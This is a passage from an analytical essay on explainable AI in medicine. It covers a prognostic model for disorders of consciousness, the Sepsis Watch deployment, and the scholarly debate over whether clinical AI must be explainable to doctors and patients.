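Scanners are another source of uncertainty. Among 40 healthy volunteers, Song and colleagues found that clearer scans tended to score higher on the imaging part of the model (a correlation of 0.36), and they advised hospitals to standardise their scanning. A study of coma after oxygen loss, *MRI markers of brain network integrity relate to neurological outcome*, found that the hospital where a patient was scanned affected the measured connectivity of eight of ten brain networks. The two exceptions were the default mode and executive control networks, which provide four of the recovery model's five brain inputs. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to use the model elsewhere.

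A hospital could run the test that the physician in the example lacks, but no outside team appears to have published a validation of this model. Le Cause, Bonanno and colleagues (2024), in *Prognostic Evaluation of Disorders of Consciousness by Using Resting-State fMRI*, reviewed ten years of research and included only 12 studies, most of them small. They did not include Song and colleagues' study. Newer models often use other evidence. Feng and Zhang (2026), in *Construction and validation of a prognostic model for clinical outcomes*, used bedside scales, laboratory values and other clinical data from 304 patients. *Prediction of emergence from the minimally conscious state at 6 months*, also from 2026, bases its model on clinical and electrical measurements and recommends adding fMRI in future work.

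Outside validation is feasible in this field. In *Predicting Long-Term Recovery of Consciousness in Prolonged Disorders of Consciousness*, Magliacano, Liuzzi and colleagues (2022) tested an index that combines the six parts of the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. Their 143 patients differed from the patients used to develop it in age, cause of injury and time since injury, yet its predictions were correct for 80% of them at six months, one year and two years. This gives a physician some reason to trust an index in a new place without knowing exactly what makes it work. Nyrup and Robinson's conclusion therefore matters most where an index has not been tested on new patients.

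### Combining the score with other evidence

A doctor using the model will also have other information about the patient. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a blood test for an enzyme that correlates with recovery. One patient has a predicted score of 18 but tests negative, while another has a predicted score of 13 and tests positive. Which patient should get priority for treatment depends partly on whether the enzyme and the brain scan provide separate evidence. If the brain activity that the model relies on also produces the enzyme, a positive blood test adds little to a high score.

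The following calculation illustrates how much this matters. It is not from Nyrup and Robinson's paper, and the figures for the blood test are invented. In the training set, 13 of the 63 patients recovered (about 21%), so among 1,000 similar patients, about 206 would recover and 794 would not. In the Beijing test set, the model identified 10 of the 12 patients who recovered and 12 of the 13 who did not. At these rates, it would correctly predict recovery for about 172 of the 206 and wrongly predict it for about 61 of the 794. About 74% of its predictions of recovery (172 of 233) would be correct.

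Now suppose the blood test is positive for 60% of the patients who will recover and 20% of those who will not. A positive result is three times as common in the first group, so its likelihood ratio is 3. If the test is independent of the model among patients with the same outcome, these percentages also hold for the patients whom the model expects to recover. About 103 of the 172 who recover and 12 of the 61 who do not will then test positive, so a patient with both positive results has about an 89% chance of recovery. But if the enzyme only reflects what the model has already taken into account, a positive result will be equally common in both groups, and the chance will stay at 74%.

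The two results alone do not show which figure is right. The doctor also needs to know how the body produces the enzyme, or needs a study of many patients who had both tests. Nyrup and Robinson point out that such studies quickly become impractical as the types of evidence multiply. Ten types form 45 pairs, not counting combinations of three or more. The list in Li, Ning and Fan (2025), *Prognostic factors in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, includes biomarkers, behavioural assessments, brain imaging and electroencephalography, and most of these cover several separate measurements. The starting figure of 74% is also fragile, because one more false alarm among the 13 Beijing patients who did not recover would have lowered it to about 58%.

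Double counting is a risk with existing tools. Age is one of the recovery model's inputs, so a doctor who sees a low score and then becomes even more pessimistic because the patient is old has counted age twice. The model's simplicity helps, since the doctor can check which facts it includes. Magliacano and colleagues discuss a similar problem with their index. It put 64 of 68 vegetative patients in the group with the worse outlook and 60 of 75 minimally conscious patients in the group with the better one, so it largely repeats the bedside diagnosis. They defend it because it was 4 to 7 percentage points more accurate than the diagnosis. Even so, a doctor who treated the index and the diagnosis as separate reasons for hope would be too confident.

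### Learning from practice

Even a doctor who knew how all the evidence was related might not know how much weight to give a score when treating a patient. Clinical judgement relies partly on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practising and cannot fully put into words. Nyrup and Robinson therefore think doctors need experience of working with a model as well as explanations of it. They expect doctors who use a model to discover new things that they need explained.

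Their example is Sepsis Watch, the sepsis tool mentioned earlier, which Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. It was designed for an emergency department and recalculates each adult patient's risk every hour. An earlier alert system at the hospital had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of the notifications. The team therefore gave Sepsis Watch to a group of specialist nurses, who check the patients it flags and phone the physician in charge, who decides whether to treat. Only about one in five patients flagged as high risk was a true case, so the nurses had to do more than pass on the score.

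Sendak and colleagues gave staff a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, similar to a drug label, instead of trying to explain individual scores. The sheet described the model's data, performance and proper use. It warned against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation and stated that the scores come without explanations.

Staff learned much of the rest on the job. According to Sendak and colleagues, they may have trusted the model too much at first, but they adjusted over time. The nurses also began, without being asked by the design team, to read a patient's full record before phoning so they could answer the physician's questions. Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions need to be explainable but a model's outputs do not, and that getting from an output to an explainable decision takes considerable work. On Nyrup and Robinson's definition, however, both the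 sheet and the nurses' experience made the model itself more explainable to the nurses.

The evidence for this is the developers' own account, 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation, led by an anthropologist with independent funding. It gives a good picture of how the nurses worked, but it cannot show how much their experience improved decisions, because no one compared them with nurses who lacked it.

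Doctors would find it much harder to gain such experience with the recovery model. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis during the Sepsis Watch pilot, and that Sepsis Watch's predictions covered only the next four hours. By contrast, Song and colleagues took more than two years to scan their 63 training patients, then waited at least a year for each outcome. Doctors might never discover some errors. One minimally conscious man in the Beijing test set had a predicted score of 7.75, far below the cut-off, but recovered well enough to live independently. If doctors had withdrawn life support because of that score, nobody would have found out that it was wrong.

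## Does medicine need explainable AI, and what does the framework add to that dispute?

In *AI in the UK* (2018), a House of Lords committee held that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. The committee wanted this even if it might reduce the system's "power and accuracy", according to *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble*, a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. Sepsis Watch would probably have failed this requirement, because it gave nurses scores without explanations.

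Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend towards either side. They sorted the arguments into nine themes, including trust, liability and informed consent, and concluded that the arguments rule out only black boxes that make decisions autonomously.

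Blackman and Veerapen call a system explainable if the patient or the people treating them can understand why it reached its output. In this sense, the system is still a black box to a doctor who knows only how its developers trained and tested it, whereas Nyrup and Robinson would count that knowledge towards explainability.

### Accuracy or explanation

London (2019) makes the best-known case for putting accuracy before explainability in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work, and London argues that careful testing is usually a better guide than theory. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was wrong. A hospital may therefore harm patients if it picks a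 less accurate model because its staff can understand it.

Critics reply that test results for AI models don't transfer to practice as well as those for drugs. Google built a system to detect diabetic eye disease that was about 90% accurate on well-lit, centred images. In practice, many images were blurry or poorly lit, and the system often could not read them (Theunissen and Browning 2022, *Putting explainable AI in context*). Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures come from the training data and the testing, and that explaining each output would not prevent them. They are right about this example, because when the system rejects an image a nurse has taken, there is no output to explain.

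The House of Lords committee was concerned with people affected by a decision, and some of its witnesses worried that people could not contest a decision they did not understand. London is mainly concerned with clinicians and institutions that have to choose the tool that will do patients the most good. Someone could agree with both, and hold that trial results are enough for choosing a tool that reads scans but that a patient refused a transplant should be told why. The two positions conflict only if nobody can explain the most accurate tool to the patient. The committee would then give up some accuracy, and London would not. Nyrup and Robinson's framework cannot settle this conflict because it does not rank purposes.

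Blackman and Veerapen argue that requiring explainability can never improve the best performance available. Let *A* be the set of all algorithms that could do a task, *E* the explainable ones among them, and *f* a measure of performance. Since every member of *E* is also in *A*, the highest value of *f* in *E* cannot exceed the highest value in *A*. This is correct, but the two values may be equal, so requiring explainability may not lower the best performance at all. The argument also concerns the best algorithms that could exist, which may not be the ones developers manage to build.

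Another difficulty is that the set *E* in Nyrup and Robinson's definition is not fixed. The fact sheet for Sepsis Watch, for example, took staff time, but it made the model more explainable to nurses without changing its outputs or accuracy.

### Explaining the institution behind the model

Theunissen and Browning think that doctors need what they call an institutional explanation, rather than an accuracy score or an explanation of each output. An institutional explanation tells doctors why they should rely on a system in their own practice. It covers how the designers worked with clinicians, how they measured accuracy, what they did to avoid bias, which values shaped the design, and when someone will audit the system again. Theunissen and Browning cite Nyrup and Robinson for the idea that explanations should address the concerns of the people who rely on the system. Institutional explanations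 are for medical professionals, who have to decide when to use the system and be able to discuss it with patients.

Theunissen and Browning's main example is a model that predicted that people with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. Doctors distrusted it, because pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma. But the prediction was accurate, since hospitals treated these patients sooner and more intensively. Theunissen and Browning argue that a post-hoc explanation would have listed asthma as the most important factor and left the doctors just as puzzled. The doctors needed to know that the model predicted outcomes *given the usual care* for each patient.

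This seems right if the doctors want to understand the odd prediction, but post-hoc explanations are more useful than it suggests for discovering that something is odd. Suppose a hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home. The hospital needs to know who would be safe *without* intensive care, which the model does not predict. A doctor who learns that asthma lowers the predicted risk has a reason to ask why, even if the explanation doesn't contain the answer.

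Institutional explanations can also go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used an algorithm from the company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate quickly, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was arguably no riskier than the alternatives when hospitals knew very little. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed, and doctors could no longer justify relying on the algorithm without independent tests.

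One weakness of the proposal is that the institution explains itself. Theunissen and Browning say that institutional explanations should "assuage the professionals' doubts", but a company could do this with a well-written brochure. Nyrup and Robinson's second question, about what the doctors must be able to infer, sets a stricter standard. By that standard, a reassuring explanation still fails if doctors cannot tell from it which patients the system is likely to get wrong.

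### Do explanations improve doctors' decisions?

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) defends post-hoc explanations, which Theunissen and Browning find insufficient. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would be the same as the model and could replace it. Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts' explanations often don't match the process that produced their judgements either, yet people still rely on those explanations. They argue that a post-hoc explanation can still help doctors predict how a model's output would change with its inputs, tell good outputs from bad ones, and justify their own decisions.

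Rudin's argument matters most to people who want to know exactly how the model works, such as an engineer looking for a fault. Hatherley and colleagues are concerned with clinicians who use the model's outputs. An approximate explanation can be inadequate for the engineer but still help the clinician, so Rudin and Hatherley and colleagues disagree partly about what the explanation is for. Experiments are needed to establish whether such explanations do help clinicians.

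Hatherley and colleagues report a 2024 experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists used AI to look for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The experiment compared a black-box system with and without saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with the maps. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

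This second result is important because accuracy can rise even when doctors become worse at catching errors. In an invented example, an AI system is right about 900 of 1,000 X-rays. Without explanations, doctors accept 810 of its 900 correct outputs and overrule 50 of its 100 mistakes, so they get 860 cases right. With explanations, they trust the system more. They accept 873 of the correct outputs but overrule only 20 of the mistakes, so they get 893 cases right. Their accuracy has risen by 3.3 percentage points, but they now miss 80 of the AI's mistakes instead of 50. If the explanations were meant as a safeguard against the AI's errors, they have failed.

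Saliency maps also suit this task unusually well, because a radiologist can look at the highlighted area and judge whether it contains a lesion. The result may not carry over to prognosis, since a doctor using the recovery model cannot tell by looking at a brain region whether the patient will be conscious in a year.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Hatherley and colleagues cite studies in which post-hoc explanations increased automation bias (the habit of relying on a machine instead of checking), or made the human-AI team perform worse than it did without explanations. In another study they cite, participants reported trusting explanations that gave no information about a recommendation about as much as real ones. Blackman and Veerapen point to findings that clinicians given explanations still struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. Hatherley and colleagues suggest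 making doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's, or wait thirty seconds for its output.

Many such studies measure trust, which is a poor guide to whether an explanation has worked. A review of cancer research, *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, notes that explanations can raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged. Any of these could be an improvement, depending on how good the system is. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* describes work by Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and a co-author, who want researchers to specify the decision an explanation should improve and work out the range of performance possible in that task. A gain of 4.7 points would be impressive if the largest possible gain were 6 points, but much less so if it were 30. This is close to Nyrup and Robinson's demand for a stated purpose, but it adds a way to measure success.

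### Do doctors want understanding or justification?

Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues (2024) raise a different challenge, about the link between explanation and understanding. In *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine*, they argue that doctors who consult a diagnostic AI system typically want justification for its diagnosis.

Nyrup and Robinson discuss a 32-year-old woman with dark urine, a high fever and a dry cough. An AI system diagnoses haemolytic anaemia, in which the body destroys its own red blood cells. When the doctor asks why it isn't acute leukaemia, the system gives a reason to prefer its diagnosis. Anaemia accounts for all the findings, whereas leukaemia would not explain why her blood contains no blasts (immature blood cells) or why it contains an antibody that reacts against red cells.

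Bodlović and colleagues take understanding to include the ability to reason correctly about similar cases. Someone who understood the diagnosis could say whether it would change if the woman had once been addicted to drugs. She wasn't, so they think knowing this doesn't help her. They add that a person may understand something despite holding false beliefs or ignoring evidence, but a doctor making a diagnosis must avoid both.

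They concede that a doctor who could not say how the diagnosis would change if the patient had no fever might not know how much the fever matters, and that ruling out leukaemia requires thinking about what leukaemia would look like. They conclude that the doctor's real goal is accurate diagnosis, and that both justification and understanding are welcome when they help achieve it.

Nyrup and Robinson have a good reply, because they require only the inferences that serve the purpose, not the ability to reason about every similar case. If the doctor has to choose between anaemia and leukaemia, the relevant inferences include "the missing blasts count against leukaemia" and "I should accept this diagnosis". Information that lets the doctor draw these inferences makes the system more explainable and also provides justification. This purpose also requires accuracy, which answers the worry about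 false beliefs.

However, this reply uses "explainable" in a way that most people in the dispute would find strange. Suppose the system gives no reasons, but the doctor knows that it has been right in 98% of similar cases. The doctor can competently infer that the diagnosis is probably correct. If no other purpose is salient, the system is then explainable to that doctor to a considerable extent, and London's demand for accuracy becomes a demand for one kind of explainability.

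The difference between a track record and reasons also matters when the doctor disagrees with the system. The doctor may have noticed something that wasn't in the model's inputs, or overlooked something that the model used. A figure of 98% doesn't distinguish these possibilities, so the doctor at least needs to know which findings the model used. Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors already weigh clinical guidelines against their own judgement, even though about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. But a doctor can usually read what a guideline recommends and for whom, and can see when it doesn't cover an unusual patient.

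### What patients need to know

Blackman and Veerapen think the audience for clinical explanations is obviously the clinician, who can paraphrase them for the patient, as with a lab result. Keeling and Nyrup, in *Explainable Machine Learning, Patient Autonomy, and Clinical Reasoning*, start from the prevailing view in medical ethics that patients should make their own decisions, using the medical evidence and their own beliefs and values. On this view, patients need to understand the reasons for a diagnosis before they can give informed consent to treatment. An opaque system can hide these reasons, as well as the value judgements behind a recommendation, such as how much discomfort a few more months of life are worth.

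Keeling and Nyrup ask what needs explaining, to whom, in what way and when. Nyrup and Robinson's four questions don't include timing, but it can matter a great deal to patients, because an explanation given after an operation can't help them decide whether to have it. Keeling and Nyrup argue that the answers to these questions depend on how clinical reasoning works. Their account draws on the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who studied abduction, the step from puzzling facts to a hypothesis that would explain them.

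Blackman and Veerapen deny that informed consent requires an explanation of the AI's output. Patients already consent to treatment for conditions with no known cause, and by some estimates up to two-thirds of patients have at least one symptom that never receives a biomedical explanation. They also argue that a clinician who has other evidence for a treatment recommendation can explain the decision to the patient without explaining the AI, while a clinician who has none cannot assess the AI's explanation and has to rely on its track record anyway.

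The dilemma works for medical reasons but less well for values. Theunissen and Browning describe a friend of one of them whose cancer had been removed after gruelling chemotherapy. Her doctors said a system had predicted that another round would significantly lower the chance of the cancer returning. They could not tell her how its developers had trained it, which cancers it was most reliable for or which factors it had used, and she found them very pushy. This is one anecdote, but it shows what a patient might need. Even with no other evidence, her doctors could have told her that the system predicted recurrence and did not account for how miserable the treatment would make her, so that she could weigh that herself.

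Explanations have another purpose when hospitals ration care. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fairness requires explainability when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources, because patients should be able to check and challenge how the hospital decided. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a human who makes the final decision can give the reasons for it. That is true only if the human weighs the case. If staff nearly always follow the AI's score, the reasons they give may have had little to do with who received care.

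### From giving information to interacting

Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) revise the original framework in *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, presented at the FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They argue that explanation is better understood as interaction than as the transfer of information.

The revision draws on activity theory, which studies people's actions as part of a larger activity with its own goals, tools, rules and community. Researchers had already applied this theory to XAI. *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation* (2020), a paper on AI that moderates online communities, treats an expert's explanation as a tool that enters an activity already under way. For example, a moderation decision may depend on the community's rules, so explaining only the algorithm would leave out part of the reason for the decision.

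Nyrup and colleagues apply their revised framework to three cases: feature attribution, which is the kind of explanation LIME provides, interface design, and the teaching of AI literacy in classrooms. They want to connect XAI with research on AI literacy, because the two often proceed separately even though both aim to help people use AI in an informed way. They argue that the quality of an explanation depends partly on technical properties, such as how faithful it is to the model, and partly on how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and contexts.

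In *A Context-Sensitive Approach to XAI in Music Performance*, Privato and Armitage (2023) had already applied the framework outside medicine, to concert audiences, ensembles and individual musicians. They argued that a musician comes to understand an AI instrument through practice.

An interactive explanation would suit the doctor who asked about leukaemia, because the system's designers could not have known which alternative that doctor would suspect, and a fixed explanation might have discussed the wrong one. But interactive explanations are harder to test. The radiologists in Senoner's experiment could all receive the same kind of map, whereas two doctors who question a system may get different answers, and one may never ask the question that would have exposed a mistake.
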